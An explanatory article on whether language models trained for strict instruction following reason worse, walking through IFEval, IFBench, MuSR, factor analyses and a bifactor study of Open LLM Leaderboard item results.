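# Do AI models that follow instructions strictly reason worse, and is fine-tuning the cause?

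## What do instruction-following tests and open-ended reasoning tests measure?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Some benchmarks measure strict instruction following, or whether an answer obeys explicit, checkable demands such as a word limit or a required keyword. Others measure reasoning, or whether a model can combine many pieces of information over several steps and reach the right conclusion. In 2026, researchers analysed more than 4,000 open models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that the two kinds of score rise together less than expected, given that a stronger model tends to be stronger at most things. One proposed explanation is that training which improves one ability damages the other.

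### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After this stage, the model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it is awkward to use because it only continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer.

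Fine-tuning, or post-training, loosely refers to all training after pretraining. In instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps training the model to predict text, using examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Preference tuning often uses reinforcement learning, with a second model scoring answers in place of human judges. When an ordinary program can score the answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by counting words, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

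In practice, developers chain these stages together. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a public pretrained model in eight stages. The first is instruction tuning on about nine million examples. Reinforcement learning follows for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, in that order, and the last stage is reinforcement learning from preferences. Chang, Cheng and colleagues point out that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Training one skill could therefore, at least in principle, weaken another.

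A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. At first, users prompted for it with phrases like "think step by step". Developers now also train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. For example, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, begins every response with a block of reasoning. Users can adjust the depth of that reasoning but cannot turn it off.

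### IFEval and its successor

Instruction following is hard to grade. Human graders are slow and expensive, models used as graders make errors, and an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no exact standard for passing. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only instructions that a short program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. Some set the length of the answer, such as a maximum number of words or an exact number of bullet points, and some give keywords that the answer must include or avoid. Others require the whole answer to be in lowercase, in a named language, in JSON (a data format) or without commas.

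IFEval measures whether a response follows the form requested in a prompt, not the quality of its content. For example, one prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, a request for the name, location and year, and the instruction "Use less than 487 words." The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in a single line, and it passes. The program only counts the words, so an answer naming the wrong builder would also pass if it stayed under the limit.

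Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen demands to each basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations (for example, five paragraphs in under 20 words) and to vary the phrasing, then checked and edited the prompts by hand.

There are two ways to score the answers. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which fails some answers unfairly. For example, a model told to end an email with a certain sentence may put that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore also checks the answer with the asterisks removed, with the first line removed (in case it is only "Sure, here it is:"), with the last line removed, and with every combination of these changes. If any version passes, the answer passes. This passes some answers unfairly, since an answer that exceeds its word limit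 may meet it once the first line is removed.

Accuracy can also be counted per instruction or per prompt. If a prompt makes three demands and the answer meets two, the answer scores two out of three per instruction but zero per prompt, because a prompt counts only if every demand in it is met. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, scored 76.9% per prompt under strict scoring and 85.4% per instruction under loose scoring, with the other two combinations in between.

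The standard IFEval figure is the strict score per prompt, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) instead gives the average of all four IFEval scores, which would have raised GPT-4's result by about four points. Small differences between IFEval figures from different developers may therefore reflect only the choice of score.

A bigger problem is that developers can easily use a checker this simple to train models. They can generate unlimited prompts from IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction and reward the model for passing. By July 2025, many models with as few as two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned these particular kinds of instruction rather than the general skill, and built IFBench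 to test this.

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of demand, including counting, copying and manipulating words and sentences. One asks for a 2:1 ratio of declarative sentences to questions. Pyatkin and colleagues combined the demands with previously unpublished user requests, and human annotators checked that each demand suited its request. As in IFEval, a program checks the responses and produces both strict and loose scores, but the loose score is usually the main one reported for IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

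Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the tests as overfitting, which is success on familiar cases that does not carry over to new ones. The gap alone doesn't quite show this, because they also chose demands for their difficulty. One of their training experiments is more persuasive. They trained a model on the same kinds of demand as IFEval but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than the same model trained on the tested range. If the model had learned to follow sentence limits in general, the change in range should not have affected its performance.

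### How much room is left on IFEval

Current models score close to the maximum on IFEval, according to their developers' own figures. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's announcement of a model released in February 2026, compares six large models, which score between 90.9% and 94.8%. Small models score nearly as high. Qwen's model card for a version with four billion parameters reports 89.8%.

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | Source |
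|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 70.9 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.8 | 59.2 | Qwen |
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 | Chang and colleagues |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone moves a score of 93% by about two points in either direction, and the test can hardly rank the six large models that Alibaba Cloud compared. On IFBench, the same six models' scores span 18 points and the order is different, with Qwen3.5-397B rising from fifth to first. The newer test also leaves room for higher scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares seven open models that score between 57.7% and 82.9% on IFBench. The model card for Qwen3.8 reports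 IFBench but not IFEval.

The ceiling is recent, though. In the 2024 report on InternLM2, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on IFEval, the second-best result among the models of that size in the comparison. IFEval scores vary a lot among older open models, and a statistical comparison needs that variation.

High scores are also somewhat brittle. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added nine close variants of each IFEval prompt and tested 46 models on the resulting benchmark, IFEval++. For example, a prompt might ask for a blog post about sleeping well, in at least 400 words. Three variants reword the request, and three add a harmless extra demand, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change the original demand slightly, for instance to "around 450 words". A model gets credit only if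 it passes all ten versions.

GPT-5 fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rewording alone had a smaller effect. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three of its rewordings 90.4% of the time.

Some of this fall follows from arithmetic. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random, which is GPT-5's failure rate on the originals, would pass ten in a row only about 66% of the time. The lower figures therefore don't show that the new versions are harder, but they do show that a model that passes one version of a request may fail the next, so a single IFEval score is a rather rough measure of compliance. The stricter measure also changes the models' ranking. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on ordinary IFEval and seventh on IFEval++.

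### MuSR

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, set out to test reasoning that a reader cannot reduce to formulas. The name stands for multistep soft reasoning, and the "soft" part is common sense. Each of the 756 items consists of a story, usually several hundred words long, and a multiple-choice question. Here is one of the murder mysteries, much shortened:

> Someone has killed Mack with a nunchaku at a bungee-jumping site. His housemate Ana left home in the same car as him that morning. He had pressured her into signing up to jump, although her faith forbids it, and he used to ridicule that faith in front of others. She cleans the car obsessively. Mackenzie practises martial arts, and a security camera recorded him buying nunchaku a week earlier. He admits he was at the site. He had been the top candidate for team captain, but the post went to Mack. Who is the most likely murderer,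 Mackenzie or Ana?

The answer is Mackenzie. Under the question's rules, the murderer must have a means, a motive and an opportunity. Nothing connects Ana with the weapon, and her car cleaning is a misleading clue.

Sprague and colleagues generated such stories by working backwards from the solution. They first decided that the murderer has a means, a motive and an opportunity, while the innocent suspect has two of these plus something merely suspicious. GPT-4 then expanded each of these core facts into a reasoning tree, in which every statement follows from the statements below it. For example, "Mackenzie has a means" rests partly on his owning nunchaku, which follows from two facts for the story (he bought some, and the detective found some at his house) and common sense about what buying something implies. Automatic checks rejected giveaways, such as the word "motive" low in a tree.

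In the last step, GPT-4 wrote the story chapter by chapter from the facts at the bottom of the trees. It left out the common-sense knowledge, which the reader has to supply. Solving a typical mystery takes about ten steps of inference.

The other two story types use the same method. In object placements, people move things around while others may or may not notice, and the reader has to say where one person would look for an object. The right answer is the last place that person saw it go, which may not be where it is. In team allocations, the reader has to divide three people between two tasks, using hints about their skills and how well they get along with each other.

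Guessing at random on MuSR gives 50% on the murder mysteries, 24.6% on object placements and 33.3% on team allocations, or about 36% over the whole test. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, scored between 94% and 100%, so the stories contain the information needed to answer the questions. GPT-4 scored 80.4%, 60.9% and 68.4% with a prompt that explained how to approach each type of problem. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 50.8%, 29.3% and 36.8% with the same help. Much of the difference between weak models' scores on MuSR is therefore luck, whereas IFEval has trouble separating strong models.

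Scores also depend on the prompt. On the murder mysteries, GPT-4 scored 64.8% when given only the story and the question, and 65.6% when asked to think step by step. It scored 80.4% when the prompt also explained that a murderer needs means, motive and opportunity. When Sprague and colleagues read a small sample of the models' chains of thought, one common fault was ignoring these instructions, for example by convicting a suspect on a strong motive alone. So a MuSR score can depend partly on following instructions, though of a looser kind than a word limit.

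Every item in tests like MuSR has exactly one correct option, so scoring takes no judgement. These tests are often described as open-ended, which can mislead, because only the reasoning is open-ended. The reader has to decide which details matter, supply the missing common sense and weigh one suspect against another, and no fixed procedure does this for every story.

### Covariance, correlation and the puzzle

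To say whether two scores go together across many models, statisticians use covariance and correlation. The five models in this table are invented.

| Model | IFEval | MuSR | IFEval minus average | MuSR minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | −20 | −4 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 34 | −10 | −8 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 50 | +10 | +8 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 46 | +20 | +4 | 80 |

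The average is 60 on IFEval and 42 on MuSR. For each model, take its distance from the average on each test and multiply the two distances. The product is positive when a model is above average on both tests or below average on both, and negative when it is above on one and below on the other. Covariance is the average of these products, here 320 / 5 = 64. (Statistical software often divides by one less than the number of models, which gives 80.)

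The size of a covariance depends on how widely the scores spread, so a figure of 64 is hard to interpret on its own. Correlation removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by the product of the two scores' standard deviations, which measure their typical distance from the average. Here the standard deviations are about 14.1 and 5.7, so the correlation is 64 / (14.1 × 5.7), or about 0.8. Correlation lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the scores rise together in a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

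IFEval and MuSR scores have a strong correlation of 0.8 across the whole range of ability, but among models of similar ability, a higher score on one can go with a lower score on the other. A and B are both weak models, and B does better than A on IFEval but worse on MuSR. D and E are both strong, and again the one with the higher IFEval score has the lower MuSR score.

The 2026 analysis of the 4,000 open models reported a pattern of this sort. Once general ability was accounted for, results on IFEval and MuSR items were less correlated than expected, and some recorded characteristics of the models were linked to better results on one and worse results on the other. Training for concise, compliant answers may reduce a model's exploratory reasoning, and training for long reasoning may reduce its compliance. But a correlation across thousands of models is different from a change that training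 causes in a single model, and both are different from interference within a single answer, as when a word limit keeps a model from working a problem through. Any of the three could hold without the others. The pattern across models might also come from the statistics or the way the tests were scored, even if there is no trade-off.

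## Across all models, do the better instruction followers reason worse?

Across language models as a whole, the better instruction followers are usually the better reasoners too, because large, well-trained models score higher than small ones on most tests. A trade-off between the two skills could still exist, because the raw correlation mixes differences in overall strength with differences in what developers trained for.

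### One factor behind ten benchmarks

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They found that one factor was enough to account for the pattern. It explains 75% of the variance in the scores, which is a measure of how widely they spread.

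One of the ten benchmarks, IFBench, tests strict instruction following. Its loading, the correlation between its scores and the factor, is 0.861, the sixth highest. Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 74% for IFBench. The average share across all ten benchmarks is the overall figure of 75%.

If two benchmarks had only the factor in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings. The last column of this table applies that rule to IFBench.

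| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Implied correlation with IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 0.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.926 | 0.80 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 0.79 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 0.75 |
| IFBench | Strict instruction following | 0.861 | – |
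| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 0.834 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.825 | 0.71 |
| τ-Bench | Conversations that require using tools | 0.818 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.768 | 0.66 |

All of these correlations are strongly positive. If training for compliance damaged reasoning enough to outweigh differences in models' overall strength, IFBench would have a low or negative loading. However, these correlations are inferred from the one-factor model, and the actual correlation between two tests may be somewhat higher or lower. The ten benchmarks also don't include IFEval or MuSR. AA-LCR is probably the closest to MuSR, because both require a model to combine information scattered through a long text.

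Other collections of tests also show a general factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) found one among 65 models on 163 tasks. It is less clear what the factor represents. Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. Size predicts performance so well that when a factor analysis leaves it out, the general factor tends to reflect size instead. Kearns's evidence comes from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult logic and language puzzles, so it doesn't directly concern instruction following.

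Instruction following seems to depend less on model size than reasoning does. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) modelled the scores of 285 open models on 12 benchmarks using four underlying skills. They estimated how each skill grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The coefficient was 0.19 for instruction following, 0.66 for the skill that BBH measures and 0.84 for common-sense reasoning. Cai and colleagues call this unsurprising because models often acquire instruction following after pretraining.

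Size doesn't fully explain the correlation between instruction following and reasoning, at least for common-sense reasoning. Cai and colleagues also estimated how skilled each family of models is beyond what its size and amount of training data predict. By this measure, families that were better at following instructions also tended to be better at common-sense reasoning, with a correlation above 0.5. The common-sense test was HellaSwag, in which models pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, a much simpler task than solving a MuSR mystery.

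### Does one ability lead to the other?

A correlation can't show whether one ability helps the other or whether both have a common cause. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues tried to infer the causal order from benchmark scores alone. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that ran thousands of open models on the same six tests: IFEval, MuSR, BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

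Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few pretrained models, called base models. Fine-tuned versions of a stronger base model tend to score higher on all six tests, so differences between base models alone make scores on the tests correlate. Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the descendants of each base model separately. Their main result covers the descendants of four base models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion each.

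The method first looks for combinations of the six scores that vary independently within each group of descendants. It then tries different ways of matching and ordering these combinations, and keeps the arrangement that best fits a single hierarchy shared by all four groups. The resulting hierarchy has three abilities. General problem solving, which tracks BBH and MMLU-Pro, comes first and affects instruction following, which tracks IFEval. Both affect advanced mathematics.

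Each ability in the chain is a weighted sum of the abilities before it, plus a source of variation of its own. For the descendants of Llama-3-8B, the estimate is:

instruction following = 2.76 × general ability + 24 × own source

In this group, general ability has a standard deviation of 5.69, and the source of variation specific to instruction following has a standard deviation of 1. General ability therefore contributes a spread of 2.76 × 5.69, or about 15.7, to instruction following, compared with 24 from the specific source. If the two sources are independent, the correlation between general ability and instruction following is 15.7 / √(15.7² + 24²), or about 0.55. The same calculation gives between 0.37 and 0.62 for the other three groups. General ability and instruction following are thus also positively correlated among models that share a base model, although the correlations are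 weaker than those the 156-model analysis implies.

Reading the chain as cause and effect requires several assumptions:

- The six scores are linear combinations of a few abilities, and the combinations are the same for every base model.
- The abilities have a fixed causal order without loops. The strength of each effect may differ between base models, but the order may not.
- Apart from the base model, no hidden cause affects two abilities at once, so each ability's own source of variation is (nearly) independent of the others.
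- These sources don't follow a bell curve, and each has a different distribution. Otherwise the method couldn't separate them.
- The strengths of the effects differ enough between base models to reveal the order.

The third assumption, that every pair of abilities is causally related, is the hardest to accept here. A developer who fine-tunes carefully on good data may improve both instruction following and general problem solving without either ability causing the other. The method would still place them in a causal order. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

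The order of the chain also depends on which base models are included. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first ability in the chain changed from general problem solving to something like a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised abilities. They found traces of both patterns in the original four groups and concluded that it was hard to say which should come first. The link from instruction following to mathematics was more stable. The three-ability model fits MuSR worse than any other test on the leaderboard, so the chain is weak evidence about the kind of reasoning that MuSR measures.

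Jin and colleagues also tested this more directly by fine-tuning four base models on IFEval's own prompts. They used answers from GPT-4, which they had told to be concise and follow the instructions strictly. This is close to the training that supposedly harms reasoning. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the base models and with the average for instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised in mathematics.

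| Base model | IFEval, base (%) | IFEval, trained on it (%) | IFEval, instruct average (%) | MuSR, base (%) | MuSR, trained on IFEval (%) | MuSR, instruct average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 53 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 61 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 82 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 57 | 44 | 42 | 42 |

The IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the models were trained on the test's own prompts. The MuSR scores are more informative, and they barely changed. Three models lost one or two points and the fourth gained one. With 756 items, chance alone moves a MuSR score by nearly two points, so these changes could be noise. The instruct averages changed in the same directions, by slightly more, from a loss of four points to a gain of three. This is at most a hint of a trade-off, and the MuSR scores were so close to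 guessing (about 36%) that the models had little reasoning ability to lose.

Across the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues estimated the average effect of fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned models with pretrained ones, adjusting for pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in pretraining). They estimated that fine-tuning raised IFEval by 13.9 points, MATH by 3.7 and MuSR by 1.6, and lowered BBH by 0.9, GPQA by 2.2 and MMLU-Pro by 4.4. On these figures, fine-tuning on average lowered scores on tests that depend more on knowledge, while slightly improving MuSR. Jin and colleagues warn that the estimates might not be causal. For example, if developers tended to choose Qwen models for mathematical projects because those models respond well to mathematical training, part of the estimated gain would come from the choice of model rather than from fine-tuning in general.

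Other comparisons give mixed evidence. Cai and colleagues report that an earlier analysis by Maia Polo and colleagues found instruction-tuned models to be better at following instructions and worse at reasoning. Cai and colleagues also compared the Yi-1.5 models with their chat versions, which developers had tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. The chat versions were clearly better at following instructions but differed very little in the other three skills.

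### The answer depends on the compliance test

So far, the measures of strict compliance have been IFEval and IFBench, but a different test can rank the same models quite differently. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) suspected that models follow ordinary instructions partly because those instructions ask for what training already rewards. Their benchmark, *Inverse IFEval*, asks for the opposite. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover eight kinds of unusual demand. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks for an answer in exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third.

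A short program can't check most of these demands, so language models grade the answers. Zhang and colleagues chose a grading model and instructions for each kind of demand, and the grades matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its high setting, had the best overall score in both languages, and it also ranked near the top on IFEval. Models that answer without a long chain of thought generally did much worse on Inverse IFEval than on IFEval. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct fell from 5th to 15th. The same model also has a reasoning version, called "Thinking", and the two make a useful comparison. These are some of their scores on the English questions:

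| Kind of demand | Instruct (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 40.3 | 54.2 |
| Answer some easy questions wrongly on purpose | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Avoid the usual layout | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Write code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Notice that the question itself is faulty | 34.8 | 5.9 |

Overall, the version trained to reason complies better, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off predicts. The individual rows are less consistent. In English, the Instruct version was slightly better at leaving out comments, though it was worse in Chinese. It was far better at noticing faulty questions in both languages. One of these questions asks how many televisions two workshops can assemble in 20 days, at 36 and 40 a day. The correct answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should point out that none of them is right.

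Noticing a faulty question is arguably not compliance, since the question contains no instruction to look for faults. Several of Inverse IFEval's other demands require planning. For example, a model that has to answer exactly five of ten questions correctly must keep count, which it can do in a chain of thought. Reasoning models may therefore do better on the test partly because it requires reasoning. Whether good instruction followers reason worse depends on what the instructions demand, and results for word limits and required keywords may not carry over to other kinds of compliance.

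### How a positive correlation can hide a trade-off

Suppose that a model's instruction-following score is a + t and its reasoning score is a − t, where a is general ability and t is how far the developer favoured compliance over reasoning in tuning. Each unit of t then trades one point of reasoning for one point of instruction following. Suppose also that a and t are independent, so developers of strong and weak models are equally likely to favour compliance.

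The covariance between the two scores is then:

Cov(a + t, a − t) = Var(a) − Var(t)

The terms that multiply a by t cancel out. Each score has a variance of Var(a) + Var(t), so the correlation is:

(Var(a) − Var(t)) / (Var(a) + Var(t))

With a variance of 4 for ability and 1 for tuning emphasis, this comes to 3 / 5, or 0.6. Four invented models are enough to show it, with all numbers measured from the average:

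| Model | Ability (a) | Emphasis (t) | Instruction following (a + t) | Reasoning (a − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, tuned for compliance | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Strong, tuned for reasoning | +2 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Weak, tuned for compliance | −2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Weak, tuned for reasoning | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

As with the five invented models earlier, the scores rise together across all the models but not among models of similar ability. Here the trade-off within each pair is exact, so the correlation among models of equal ability is −1.

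Biologists faced this problem decades ago. Animals draw on the same limited resources to reproduce and to survive, yet those that put more into reproduction don't always survive less well. *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (van Noordwijk and de Jong, 1986) attributes this to some animals obtaining more resources than others, which lets them put more into both. If animals differ more in how much they obtain than in how they divide it, those that reproduce more also tend to survive better.

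The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which models are compared. If the variance of ability in the example falls from 4 to 1, the correlation drops to 0. If the variance falls to 0.5, the correlation is about −0.33. The trade-off inside each model is the same in all three cases. A leaderboard that ranges from tiny models to very large ones has a wide spread of ability, so it should show a positive correlation even if the trade-off is real.

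A positive correlation is also compatible with no trade-off. If tuning for compliance raised the instruction-following score and didn't affect reasoning, the scores would be a + t and a, and their correlation would be about 0.89 with the same variances. Since both this figure and 0.6 are positive, and nobody knows the real variances of ability and tuning emphasis in advance, the raw correlation alone can't show whether there is a trade-off.

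In the 156-model analysis, the general factor leaves about 26% of the variance in IFBench scores and 11% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores unexplained. If all of this leftover variation came from a perfect trade-off between the two tests, their correlation would fall by √(0.26 × 0.11), or about 0.17, from the implied 0.81 to 0.64. Even then, the better instruction followers would usually be the better reasoners. To detect such a trade-off, researchers have to compare models of similar general ability, as the 2026 analysis of more than 4,000 open models attempted to do for IFEval and MuSR.

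## Where was the negative covariance found?

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found the negative covariance in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public website whose scores Jin and colleagues used for their causal analysis. The covariance appears in what is left of the results after a statistical model accounts for general ability, not in the IFEval and MuSR scores themselves.

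### The data

The data set covers the 4,287 language models submitted to the leaderboard by 13 March 2025. It contains each model's scores on the leaderboard's six benchmarks and its result on every item, almost 88 million results in total. After Hardy and colleagues dropped missing values, 531 of IFEval's 541 prompts and 712 of MuSR's 756 questions remained. The average pass rate on the IFEval items was 41.8%, so these older models' scores aren't bunched near the maximum as current models' are. On MuSR it was 42.8%, only about seven points above guessing.

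Many entries descend from the same few base models, some as compressed copies or merges (models that combine the parameters of several others), so they tend to succeed and fail on the same items. The 4,287 entries therefore provide less information than 4,287 unrelated models would.

The six benchmarks have more than 20,000 items in total, too many to analyse at once. Hardy and colleagues drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted their statistical models to that set, repeated this hundreds of times, and combined the results. This procedure should prevent a few odd items from producing a finding.

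### The bifactor model

Hardy and colleagues' preferred description of the data is a bifactor model, in which two kinds of ability affect every result:

performance on an item = λg × g + λs × s + e

Here g is the language model's general ability, which matters for all items, and s is one of six specific abilities, each of which matters only for the items of one benchmark. The loadings λg and λs express how strongly an item depends on each ability, and e is a residual unique to the item. Since the results are only passes and fails, the method assumes that each result reflects a continuous level of performance and that the language model passes when this level exceeds a threshold.

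The bifactor model assumes that general ability and the six specific abilities are all uncorrelated. It therefore implies a simple rule for the correlation between two items (on a scale where performance and the abilities each have a variance of 1):

- items from the same benchmark: λg₁ × λg₂ + λs₁ × λs₂
- items from different benchmarks: λg₁ × λg₂

An IFEval item and a MuSR item should thus correlate only to the extent that both depend on general ability. This assumption would fail in the earlier example, where instruction following was a + t and reasoning was a − t. General ability g would correspond to a, but the tuning emphasis t would raise the specific ability for one benchmark and lower it for the other, making the two negatively correlated.

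Hardy and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five alternatives. In the table below, RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures the gap between the correlations a structure implies and those in the data, so lower is better. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the structure predicts results the researchers held back. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail.

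| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One general ability behind all items | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, each depending partly on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus six specific ones, all unrelated | 0.05 | 0.95 |
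| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues use the correlated bifactor model only as a check. It suits this question because it allows the specific abilities for IFEval and MuSR to be negatively correlated, and it matches the correlations in the data best. However, it predicts held-out results much worse than the plain bifactor model, which suggests overfitting.

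Even the bifactor model fits the data imperfectly. It scores about 0.84 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual standard, though Hardy and colleagues object that researchers derived such standards from much smaller data sets. When they randomly shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted the model, the index fell only to about 0.80. Knowing which benchmark an item comes from therefore explains only some of the associations that general ability doesn't explain. The "IFEval factor" is what IFEval items have in common beyond general ability, which may not be purely skill at following instructions.

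### Testing what is left over

Suppose that an IFEval item has a loading of 0.6 on general ability and a MuSR item has a loading of 0.5. The bifactor model then implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between them. If the correlation in the data is 0.10, the difference is the residual covariance:

0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20

To express this as a correlation, divide it by the standard deviations of what general ability leaves unexplained in the two items. The unexplained variances are 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so the residual correlation is −0.20 / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about −0.29. (The specific abilities would explain some of this variance too, which would make the residual correlation somewhat stronger.)

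The raw correlation in this example is still positive. Language models that pass the IFEval item are slightly more likely to pass the MuSR item, but the link is weaker than the two items' shared dependence on general ability implies, so the statistical model overpredicts the association. The raw correlation would be negative only if the residual covariance were below −0.30, which is negative enough to outweigh the contribution of general ability.

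With thousands of pairs of items, Hardy and colleagues needed a quick way to find such cases. They used a standard test that starts from the fitted model, in which every residual covariance is zero. For one pair of items, the test calculates how steeply the likelihood of the data (strictly, its logarithm) would rise or fall if this one covariance moved away from zero. Call this slope U, and let I be the information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the covariance. Two quantities follow:

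test statistic = U² / I

expected change = U / I

The test statistic shows whether the leftover association is too large to be chance, and the usual threshold is 3.84. The expected change estimates the covariance if the model allowed it. With invented values of U = −40 and I = 200, the statistic is 8 and the expected change is −0.20, as in the example above. A negative expected change means that two items go together less than the factors imply.

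Hardy and colleagues ran this test on all six structures and averaged the results over many sets of items. The structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks correlate, but they overestimated it for IFEval and MuSR. This was the most significant overestimate across the structures, and Hardy and colleagues take it as a sign that training practices may affect the two benchmarks in opposite ways.

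The test itself can't establish this. Hardy and colleagues show mathematically what happens if language models differ in some characteristic z that the factors leave out. If z affects two items with strengths b₁ and b₂, it adds this amount to their covariance:

b₁ × b₂ × Var(z)

When a characteristic z helps with one item and hurts on the other, the product of its two effects is negative. A developer's emphasis on compliance over reasoning could be such a characteristic. But Hardy and colleagues' examples also include prompting style and artefacts of the evaluation, which would produce the same negative result. They also note that a negative expected change can come from an item that depends on a second factor or was scored the wrong way round.

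### An earlier result from the same leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues don't give the size of the overprediction in their text, but an earlier analysis gives a figure for whole benchmarks rather than single items. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a single general factor to the six benchmarks, using the leaderboard scores of 1,543 models downloaded in November 2024. The model didn't fit well enough, so Federiakin allowed residual correlations between pairs of benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the pair expected to improve the fit most. One of the correlations added this way was a negative one between IFEval and MuSR.

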